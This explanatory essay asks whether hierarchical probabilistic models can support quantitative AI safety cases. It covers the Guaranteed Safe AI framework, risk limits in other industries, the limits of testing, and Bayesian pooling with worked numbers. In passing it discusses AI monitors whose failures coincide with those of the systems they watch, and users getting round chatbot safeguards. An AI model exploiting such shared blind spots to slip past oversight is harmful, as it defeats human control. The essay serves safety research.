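# Can hierarchical probabilistic models make safety cases precise enough for real risk limits?

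## What is a quantitative safety case, and what is the disagreement about?

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be acceptably safe when people use it for a particular purpose in a particular setting. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator may have to approve one before it licenses a plant or an operator. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have become interested in writing them for the most capable AI systems. A safety case is quantitative if its main claim is a bound on the probability, or the yearly rate, of a defined harm. Reaching such a bound for an AI system requires a model of the system together with the people, machines and institutions it affects. Researchers disagree about whether the languages for writing such models already exist.

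### Claim, argument and evidence

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance once meant showing that a design followed specific rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases grew out of this criticism. Reviewers of a safety case presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case must contain an objective (the claim that the developer has to establish), arguments for that claim, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which all of this holds.

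They sketch an example in which a developer wants to offer a large general-purpose model to anyone with a free online account. The claim is that the model has a probability below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. This argument is broken down into a list of dangerous capabilities, each with a threshold that the model does not cross. The evidence is test results, a report from outside experts who attacked the system, and a record of how specialists chose the thresholds. The scope allows for about a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new case.

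Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. It does show the difficulty of supporting a numerical objective with a qualitative argument, since no number of failed capability tests can establish a risk of "one in ten million" without a model that connects test scores to deaths. In a quantitative safety case, the steps of the argument also have numbers, which are combined to calculate the overall risk bound. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) come close to this in *Safety Cases*, where they define a safety case as a rationale that the probability of catastrophe during a deployment falls below a threshold, for example 0.1%. In their framework, developers can assign a probability to each claim in the argument and aggregate them, but this step is optional.

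### The vocabulary of the dispute

A world model is an explicit mathematical description of how a system's actions change its surroundings. How much detail it needs depends on which harms the safety case covers. For a self-driving car, it might include roads, weather, sensors and other drivers, but not the stock market.

A probabilistic programming language (PPL) is one tool for writing such descriptions. Staton (2025), a computer scientist at Oxford, defines probabilistic programming as "writing statistical models by writing programs", and gives models of Covid-19 and of the Large Hadron Collider among the examples. A much smaller example is an opinion poll that comes out 51 to 49. The modeller writes a few lines of code for how votes arise from an unknown level of support, and a general-purpose algorithm then infers the levels of support that could have produced the observed votes. If the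 poll reached 100 people, and every level of support was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the leader is really ahead is about 58%. Much of the appeal is that the same software can handle a different model and different data, so the modeller doesn't need to write a new algorithm each time.

Many models in these languages are hierarchical, meaning that the parameters of individual cases come from distributions that the modeller also estimates from data. In *Gaia Network*, Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov give the example of a plant geneticist who tests a new strain of maize in several fields. The harvest in each field depends on its soil and rainfall and on the strain's average yield across all fields, which depends in turn on how much the breeding technique usually adds. Because the fields share the strain's average and the technique's usual effect, a result from one field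 shifts the estimates for the others. An analyst could treat separate deployments of an AI system the way the geneticist treats fields.

Safety engineers use "hierarchical" in another sense, for a system broken into parts. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to divide everything they deploy, including the software and staff around the AI models, into subsystems, such as an AI agent paired with a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developers then assess what harm each subsystem could cause alone and what several could cause by interacting. Redundancy can make the calculated risk much lower. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example from fault-tree analysis, a method for tracing a failure back to its possible causes. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail together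 at a rate of at most 1/n². Two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would then both miss one in a million. But if fog blinds both sensors at once, the failures are not independent, and the joint rate could be as high as one in a thousand.

The dispute involves both senses because a risk figure needs both. Layers of statistical parameters supply failure rates and show how strongly failures tend to occur together. The breakdown into parts determines how those rates combine. A language can be well suited to one of these tasks but poorly suited to the other.

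The last term, ontology, means the kinds of things, quantities and relations that a modelling language can represent. For example, nobody can state a claim about overloaded power lines in a language that has no way to represent a continuous flow of current. Kaufmann and Leventov use the word for a shared catalogue of parameters, so that "yield improvement" means the same thing in two studies. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she calls for something more general, a "meta-ontology", which is a common foundation in which people can define and combine many different modelling languages. Building this foundation would be a much larger undertaking than agreeing on a catalogue, and part of the disagreement is about which of them a safety case requires.

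### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Most of the argument takes place within a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. They argue that testing alone cannot support the claims a quantitative safety case makes. Testers may miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A car that drives a million miles without trouble gives some evidence of a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may change how they behave around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the guarantee to rest on an explicit model, and they divide the work among three components.

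The world model describes how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. It should cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. It also has to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as probabilities, like the chance of rain. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty about which probability distribution applies, when the candidate distributions have not been assigned probabilities.

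The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. For a self-driving car, it could be a set of ranked rules about lawful driving and collisions, with limits on the probability of breaking them. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation, so that engineers do not choose the risk tolerance.

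The verifier then establishes that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. In the best case it produces a certificate, a mathematical object that a simple program can check. The framework places no condition on how the AI system is built. The system may be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish the result for the system or its outputs. The result is always relative to the world model, so a proof that a car is safe applies only to the modelled roads.

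Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. For world models, level 0 leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the training data, and level 1 is a black-box simulator. Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model that someone has proved to be a faithful abstraction of physical law. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the society around it. The verifier's scale goes up to 10. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, and level 6 is probabilistic inference that would converge on the right answer given unlimited time. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. This matters for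 PPLs because their usual algorithms tend to converge in the long run without certifying the error after a finite run.

Dalrymple and colleagues still see promise in PPLs, so the disagreement is about whether probabilistic programs are enough. They call such programs "a promising formalism" for world models, name a PPL called Scenic as a way to describe driving scenarios, and suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs about systems too complicated to model by hand.

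### The two positions

Kaufmann and Leventov hold that the work can start now. They propose the Gaia Network, a web of linked probabilistic models, and say that all the capabilities they describe for it "can be implemented with today's technology". Scientists and businesses already write hierarchical models in ordinary statistical software. If they tied their parameters to a shared ontology, each new study could start from the pooled results of earlier ones, and decision-making tools could query the whole network about the likely outcomes of an action, including one that an AI system proposes. On this view, a world model for AI safety would be a "fringe benefit" of work that farmers, food companies and researchers have their own reasons to do, rather than the product of a scientific megaproject, and it would improve as they used it. Kaufmann and Leventov do not present the design as finished.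 According to a reply to a reader beneath their primer, the mechanisms for detecting collusion and modelling trust do not exist yet.

Ammann and Dalrymple think the foundation itself is missing. The systems that matter most mix digital control with continuous physics, predictable computation with random surroundings, and conventional parts with neural networks. Modelling languages exist for many of these ingredients, but Ammann argues that building on any single one would permanently limit what the programme could describe, and compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, calls a good meta-ontology, or framework for composing world models, "the hard part" and the part to work on first. He does not expect existing methods of automatic model-checking to scale well.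 In line with this view, the programme had by May 2026 moved £18 million, first meant for training AI models, to its tools for modelling and verification. Still, Dalrymple once gave the wider plan from which the programme grew about a 30% chance of working in time.

The two sides partly want different things. Kaufmann and Leventov write about approximately estimating the probabilities of outcomes to make better decisions than people make today. Ammann and Dalrymple want bounds that an outsider can check. Someone could consistently think that present tools are good enough for useful estimates but not for guarantees.

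### Four questions

The disagreement becomes easier to judge once it is split into four questions, since evidence on one often says little about the others.

One question is what the language can express, including whether it can describe both an epidemic and a circuit. The sharper issue is whether it can express ignorance. An ordinary probabilistic program defines a single probability distribution, so the modeller has to assign a probability to everything that might happen, including what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could instead list a set of possible human behaviours without probabilities, and that the verifier should check safety against every one. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the aim as a model "more conservative" than a probabilistic one. Such a model might imply only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees,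 without specifying how far below, and that may be enough for safety.

Whether models can be joined together is a separate question. A model of an electricity grid might need differential equations for the current, program code for the controllers and statistics for demand, probably written by separate teams. In the Gaia Network, models connect by exchanging estimates of the parameters they share. The Safeguarded AI programme asks for more, namely rules of composition under which a result proved about one part still holds when that part is inside a larger model. The example of the two sensors in the fog shows why someone might want such rules, since the combined figure was wrong even though both sensors' rates were correct.

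The answer must also be computed, which may be impractical even when the model is easy to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that exact Bayesian inference over possible theories of the world is typically intractable, so they look to approximations. Both camps face this difficulty. Dalrymple's doubts about model-checking concern computation, and Kaufmann, in *Gaia*, lists calculating safety assessments across a planet-sized network as one of the project's key design challenges.

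Finally, the model has to fit the world, and a better language helps least with this. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps deserves confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and the run lasts ten thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%, even if the proof is flawless. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can examine them. One commenter on Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 framework was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that cautious models of this kind could be both sound and informative enough to be useful. Ammann limits the approach to domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity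 grids and supply chains. This excludes chatbots and probably the general-purpose model in Buhl and colleagues' example.

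## How low a risk must be shown, and how precisely?

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have published numerical limits on risk for decades. These limits indicate how low a risk a model of an AI system might have to show. The rules for using the limits matter just as much, because none of these regulators judges safety by a calculated probability alone.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and industry

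The best-known figure comes from civil aviation. In the United States, makers of large aeroplanes can follow the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which grades system failures by the harm they would do. A catastrophic failure condition causes multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft. Each one must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. For a failure that might kill a small number of passengers, the limit is one in ten million.

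According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, which gives the limit of one in a billion per hour. The limit therefore assumes a list of failure conditions, and the calculation leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed.

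The unit of a risk limit matters too. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies 3 million hours a year, so a failure condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would occur about once in 333 years. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance of serious harm per answer, would do serious harm about once a day.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. With narrow exceptions, no single failure, however improbable, may lead to a catastrophe, and a purely quantitative analysis is generally insufficient because the inputs are too uncertain. The calculation leaves out errors by crews and mechanics, which the FAA considers infeasible to quantify at present. Analysts may assume that people act correctly if the warning signs are recognisable and the workload is reasonable. For complex software and electronics,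 which may be impossible to test exhaustively, manufacturers can use "development assurance", a set of disciplines for specifying, building and checking a system that become stricter as the possible harm grows. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore covers only the failures that engineers know how to quantify. A world model for an AI safety case would have to deal with much of what the aviation calculation leaves out, especially human behaviour.

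The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation for core damage, and a guideline of less than 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material. In NRC (1997), the staff proposed a figure of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, for use when an operator wants to change the terms of a plant's licence. The staff also struggled to write a practical definition of a "large release". In 1990 the Commission decided that the uncertainties were too great for such figures to serve as licensing requirements. It uses them to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, and operators must comply with the regulations themselves.

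*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which the UK Health and Safety Executive published in 2001, covers workplaces of all kinds. It sets the upper limit on the risk of death per year at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of society. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between the upper limit and that level, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the estimate still matters when it is well under the upper limit.

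HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and adds that the limits for individuals "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. On a web page updated in June 2025, HSE says it is republishing the framework and does not intend to change its principles.

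### Limits for AI

As of early December 2026, general-purpose AI had no comparable figures. Researchers have offered numbers only as illustrations. For example, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses one in ten million a year for an event that kills 1,000 people. If the HSE criterion for 50 deaths became stricter in proportion to the number killed, it would allow such an event once in 100,000 years, which is a hundred times as often. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different kinds of risk, so the comparison mostly shows how much people could disagree about the limit.

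AI developers' published safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, such as how much an AI model could help someone plan a cyberattack. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output. The risk model would also need to cover who would misuse the system, how often they would try and how often they would succeed.

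Standards and codes do not set the number either. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies should model systemic risks but define their own criteria for accepting them.

In the United States, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. These standards may or may not set a risk limit, because an auditor can check that a company follows its own procedures even if no one has decided how much risk is too much.

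Three major proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. None of the provisions Transformer describes sets a maximum probability or rate of harm. Under any of the three proposals, someone would still have to choose that maximum or decide case by case what counts as dangerous.

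Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators set tolerance levels in advance and compare developers' estimates with them, but they leave the levels to policymakers. In older industries, too, such choices are political and sometimes still unsettled. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a report on British nuclear regulation has called on the government to define the tolerability of risk for that sector.

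### When an estimate is precise enough

Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and a developer's model put the risk between 0.2 and 0.6 in 10,000. The whole range is below the limit, so the estimate is precise enough to show that the system meets it, even though the highest value is three times the lowest. A range of 0.2 to 3 in 10,000 would not be precise enough, because the risk could be well below the limit or three times as high as the limit.

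The further a risk estimate lies below the limit, the wider its range can be. An estimate between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10 million spans a factor of 1,000, yet it is precise enough for a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the range straddles the limit, the developer can either gather evidence to narrow it or make the system safer, which moves the whole range down. Making the system safer can take less effort. For example, disconnecting it from machinery it could damage may strengthen the safety case more than another year of measurement.

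An average below the limit can hide a substantial chance that the true rate is above it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the evidence leaves an 85% chance that the true rate is 0.3 in 10,000 and a 15% chance that it is 3 in 10,000. The average is about 0.7 in 10,000, which is under the limit, but there is a 15% chance that the true rate is three times the limit. The NRC uses mean estimates for its safety goals, but it also tells its staff to examine the uncertainty around the mean and to support the result with arguments that do not depend on probabilities. A regulator can reasonably decide on the average if it knows how likely the true rate is to exceed the limit, and by how much.

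The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) says a safety case should identify its uncertainties and be conservative enough to give the required confidence. Where knowledge of a risk is uncertain, inspectors may choose to concentrate on the hazard itself. A vague probability could therefore count for little with them, and they would focus on how bad the accident would be.

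### What testing can establish

The most direct way to narrow the range is to run the system and count failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. Lowering this bound to one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A single failure would raise that to about 4.7 billion hours.

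NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, but they showed that this also takes an impractical amount of testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the calculated risk is tiny. Experiments gave reason to doubt that they do, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. The same difficulty arises in confirming that the two sensors fail independently in fog.

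Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In the Bayesian part of their argument, an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will survive another t hours. The assessor would therefore need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds that the system will survive another billion.

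Because software is easy to copy, an AI system could accumulate test hours quickly. A million copies running side by side would reach 3 billion hours in about four months. However, the resulting bound would hold only for the conditions of those four months, and only for harms that testers can recognise and can accept letting happen. If the copies run in a simulator, its errors affect all of them. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that highly automated systems often work in open environments, where unspecified conditions arise and the mix of conditions shifts over time. People looking for weaknesses will also change that mix deliberately.

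Copying helps even less when the limit is on the yearly risk of a catastrophe caused by the deployment as a whole. Showing that the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is met would, by the same rule, require running the entire deployment for 30 million years without such an event.

### Combining tests with other evidence

Assessors usually have an opinion before testing starts. They may know how carefully the developers worked, have proofs about parts of the code, or have seen similar products in service. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability assigned before the tests to every possible failure rate. Few people could defend such a distribution in detail at rates near one in a billion.

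Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and several colleagues developed in the years after their 1993 paper, requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. The method then gives the least favourable result across all prior distributions that agree with those beliefs.

Before any testing, the worst-case probability of failure can be far higher than an expert believes is likely. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Peter Bishop and colleagues, considers an expert who is confident that a system's probability of failure per demand is below some bound. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that an emergency shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. That leaves a 1% chance that the bound is wrong, and in the worst case the system would then fail on every demand. The probability of failure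 on the next demand could therefore be as high as x + y − xy, where x is the doubt (0.01) and y is the bound (0.0001). This is about 1 in 100, or 100 times the expert's bound.

A modest test of 1,000 demands without a failure rules out a system that always fails and lowers the worst case to about 1.04 in 10,000. Further successes bring it closer to 1 in 10,000 but never below, because the expert claimed nothing stronger. The tests remove the doubt that the system might be very unreliable, but the low figure itself still comes from the expert's other evidence.

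The same method applies to aviation's limit. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the system contains no fault that could cause the catastrophic failure. In the worst case, all the remaining belief sits just above the limit p, where a bad system has the best chance of passing the tests. After t hours without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

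θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)).

When p is one in a billion per hour, no practical amount of testing can make up for a weak prior. With θ at 50%, reaching 95% confidence takes about 2.9 billion hours of testing, hardly better than relying on testing alone. With θ at 90%, it takes about 750 million hours, or 85,000 years. With θ at 95%, it takes no testing, because the assessor was already confident enough.

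Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the car's design gives strong reason to expect safety before road testing begins. They also found that naive attempts to be cautious can make an assessment too optimistic, and that some reliability targets remain too high to verify in practice.

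This shifts the difficulty to finding a source for the prior confidence. For conventional software, engineers can inspect the code and the process that produced it. They have much less to inspect in a neural network. Touzet and colleagues note that its internal structure comes from fitting variables to data, so its developers have no complete blueprint of how it works. Data from similar systems, pooled in a hierarchical model, might supply some of the missing confidence. Mathematical proof might supply more, which is the hope behind Safeguarded AI. Both sides of the dispute can be read as proposing ways to learn something about a system that months of testing cannot reveal.

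### Probabilities alongside fixed requirements

Because very low probabilities are hard to establish, mature industries also use requirements that don't depend on them. Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and report that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic methods. In a deterministic analysis, analysts assume that a particular accident happens, make pessimistic assumptions about the circumstances, and check whether the system withstands it, which gives a pass or a fail. In a probabilistic analysis, they try to cover all credible accidents, estimate how likely and how harmful each is, and aim to be realistic rather than pessimistic.

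In nuclear power, a deterministic analysis must show that emergency cooling protects the core after a sudden loss of coolant, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. In aviation, an aircraft must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, no matter how rarely that happens. Large-scale probabilistic analysis of nuclear plants began with the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its influence grew after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors of a kind that deterministic analysis was poor at predicting.

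In finance, by contrast, banks rely mainly on probabilistic measures such as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95% of days. Regulators add stress tests with fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession. In cybersecurity, analysts often score known vulnerabilities by severity and largely ignore how likely an attack is. Insurers are pushing for estimates of risk in money terms, but the models behind these estimates often assume that risk factors are independent and that extreme losses are very rare. Either assumption can make the worst losses look less likely than they are.

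The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which is meant to keep submarine hulls watertight and ensure that a boat can recover from flooding, is the strictest of the examples. It certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements, test results and records of materials. Probabilistic risk assessments do not count towards certification, because nobody can verify them. Submarine engineers still use probabilities for technologies without a track record, for example to estimate the chance of fires in lithium-ion batteries.

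Touzet and colleagues' term for the deterministic half of this pattern, "guarantees", fits some sectors better than others. A vulnerability score is not a guarantee, and passing a stress test shows only that a bank would survive one hypothetical recession. The term is more accurate for reactors, aircraft and submarines, where engineers can use physical laws to predict how a design will respond.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI also needs both deterministic and probabilistic analysis, and that for some extremely severe harms the probability "must be zero". Deterministic analysis can't guarantee that even for a reactor, since a plant that withstands every accident on the list may still fail in one that nobody listed. Such a list is hard to write for AI, because a general-purpose system can be used in countless settings and may find ways around a rule. Some of the worst outcomes, such as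 a loss of human control, also cannot be tested directly. They therefore want more research on AI systems that can be proved safe, and mention the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues as an example.

A probabilistic program could contribute to the probabilistic half today, but it would not satisfy SUBSAFE. The kind of certificate Dalrymple and colleagues want would answer part of the Navy's objection, because an outsider could check the calculation. The assumptions in the world model would still need the kind of evidence SUBSAFE requires, from measurements and records of the real system.

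## How does a hierarchical model turn evidence into a risk estimate?

A hierarchical risk model uses data on the smaller events that lead to a harm to estimate how often that harm will happen. The analyst defines the harm, breaks it into causal steps, and assigns a distribution to the rate or probability of each step. Shared parameters link similar cases, such as several plants with the same equipment. The analyst then updates these distributions with the observed data and combines them into a distribution for the overall risk. Nuclear engineers use a similar method, and their published figures show how precise estimates from pooled data can be.

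### From a harm to its causal steps

A hypothetical company sells an AI controller for pressure vessels at chemical plants. In its safety case, the company defines the harm as a release of toxic gas that reaches people outside the site, and it wants to estimate the number of such releases per site per year. If it had defined the harm only as "an accident", the estimate could cover anything from a burst pipe to a disaster, and nobody could compare it with a limit.

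For gas to escape, the controller must issue an unsafe command, a software monitor must let it through, and the emergency shutdown system must fail as the pressure rises. Engineers draw such combinations of failures as trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event, here the unsafe command, and branches at each barrier depending on whether the barrier works. A fault tree traces the harm back to its causes. If the harm requires several failures at once, an AND gate joins them, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and the analyst can roughly add their probabilities if they are small.

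A similar breakdown works for misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The paper estimates the number of attackers, how many attacks each attempts per year, how likely each tactic in an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. It makes these estimates first for attackers who use little or no AI, then for attackers with help from a language model.

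Each of these quantities needs a distribution, because nobody knows its true value. Analysts commonly use a gamma distribution for a rate over time, since it covers all positive numbers, and a beta distribution for a probability per attempt, since it runs from 0 to 1. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range, because there is little data on harm that AI systems have caused. A company whose controller already runs at many sites can instead learn the distribution from those sites.

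### Partial pooling

The company could estimate each site's rate of unsafe commands from that site's record alone, but most sites would have too few events. It could instead treat all the sites as one, which would give it plenty of events but hide the differences between sites. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each site's rate from both its own record and the records of the others, with more weight on the site's own record as it grows.

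The model has two layers. In the upper layer, each site's rate λ comes from a gamma distribution with shape α and a second parameter β, measured in hours. In the lower layer, the number of unsafe commands at a site follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of λ times the hours of operation.

Suppose fitting the model to the existing sites gives α = 0.5 and β = 5,000 hours. The average rate is α/β, or 1 in 10,000 per hour, which is about one unsafe command every 14 months. Rates differ a lot between sites. Half are below 0.45 in 10,000 per hour, and one in twenty is above 3.8 in 10,000.

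A new site now opens. After it has run for t hours with k unsafe commands, its rate has a gamma distribution with parameters α + k and β + t, and the mean is

(α + k) / (β + t).

In effect, the other sites contribute 5,000 hours of operation and half an unsafe command. If the new site runs for 2,000 hours without an unsafe command, its mean rate is 0.5/7,000, or about 0.71 in 10,000 per hour. The 95th percentile, the value that the rate has a 95% chance of being below, falls from 3.8 to about 2.7 in 10,000. The new site's record alone would give a 95% upper bound of 3/2,000, or 15 in 10,000. Data from the other sites therefore lower the bound by a factor of more than five.

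The same mean can take the form of a weighted average,

w × (k/t) + (1 − w) × (α/β), where w = t/(β + t).

After 2,000 hours, the site's own record has a weight of 29%. If the site had recorded one unsafe command in that time, its own rate would be 5 in 10,000, and the partially pooled estimate would be 2.1 in 10,000. After 50,000 hours, the weight would be 91%, and the other sites would hardly affect the estimate.

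Partial pooling tends to reduce the average error across a group, but it can worsen the estimate for an unusual site. A site with a true rate of 10 in 10,000 has a 14% chance of completing 2,000 hours without an unsafe command. The analyst would then estimate its rate at 0.71 in 10,000, which is 14 times too low, and even the 95th percentile would be well below the true rate. This error matters for a safety case because an unusually bad site may be the one that causes an accident.

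In practice, the analyst does not know α and β either. In a fully hierarchical analysis, the analyst gives them their own distributions and infers all the unknowns together. In a shortcut called empirical Bayes, the analyst finds the values that best fit the group and treats them as known, which makes the result look too certain unless the analyst corrects for it. The difference can be large when there are only a few sites.

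The full analysis usually needs Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw samples from distributions too complicated to calculate directly. *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (Kelly and Atwood, 2008) reported that hierarchical analysis was gaining popularity in safety assessment because of easy-to-use open-source software for MCMC. Today's probabilistic programming languages include MCMC algorithms. The program for the sites would draw α and β, then a rate for each site, then the number of events at each site.

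### Very low rates

The same formula shows that pooling helps little with limits like aviation's. For the new site's mean rate to reach one in a billion per hour, 0.5/(5,000 + t) must equal 10⁻⁹. This takes about 500 million hours, or 57,000 years, without an unsafe command. Bringing the 95th percentile that low takes 1.9 billion such hours, compared with 3 billion from testing alone.

The model gives a new site a 0.25% chance of being this safe, with a rate below one in a billion. But this figure comes almost entirely from the shape of the gamma curve near zero, and no site has run long enough to check the curve there. If α were 1 and the average stayed the same, the chance would be 0.001%, or 250 times lower. Records from a few dozen sites could be compatible with both values of α.

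For this reason, engineers rarely try to measure a very low risk directly. They measure the probabilities of failures that are common enough to count and multiply them, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the failures are independent.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose the software monitor and the shutdown system each fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million times. But perhaps both read the same pressure gauge, and a stuck gauge accounts for a tenth of each barrier's failures. If q is the probability that a barrier fails and c is the fraction of failures with a shared cause, the probability that both fail is

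cq + ((1 − c)q)².

With these numbers, the estimated risk is about 1 in 100,000, 1,000 times higher than if the barriers were independent. Almost all of that risk comes from the stuck gauge. A third barrier that read the same gauge would barely lower the risk, although a calculation that assumed independence would show a 10,000-fold reduction.

Engineers call such events common-cause failures and call this formula the beta-factor model. For larger systems, the alpha-factor model estimates separately how often an event disables two components, three components, and so on. Murray and colleagues warn that attempts to quantify AI safety cases often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

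The shared fraction would have to be about 1 in 10,000 to bring the joint probability back to around 1 in 100 million. Showing this from data alone would take about 30,000 recorded failures, none of them with a shared cause. Engineers instead look for shared causes in the design, and give barriers separate sensors, power supplies and maintenance crews. Shared causes are harder to find when one AI system monitors another, because the two may have learned from much of the same data and there is no equivalent of a wiring diagram to show which mistakes they have in common.

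A hierarchical model also accounts for a less obvious dependence, which comes from uncertainty the barriers share. Suppose the two barriers are devices of the same type with the same unknown failure probability, which has a gamma distribution with mean 1 in 10,000 and shape 0.5. If the probability is high for one device, it is high for the other too. The average chance that both fail is then 3 in 100 million, even if they have no common-cause failures. That is three times the chance if the probability were known to be exactly 1 in 10,000. Drawing the two probabilities independently would miss this increase.

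### The overall risk

The analyst usually combines the uncertain parameters by running a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each parameter, works through the tree to calculate the frequency of releases, records it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form the distribution for the overall risk.

At the new site, the mean rate is 0.71 unsafe commands per 10,000 hours, or about 0.63 a year. If the barriers are independent, the expected frequency of a release is about 6 in a billion per year. If a tenth of their failures share a cause, it is about 6 in a million per year.

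Both averages would meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. But in the version with the shared cause, uncertainty about the rate of unsafe commands alone leaves about a 21% chance that the true frequency is above the limit. Uncertainty about the barriers would widen the range further. The site's 2,000 hours of operation cannot show which version is right, because no unsafe command occurred to test the barriers.

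### Pooled data in nuclear power

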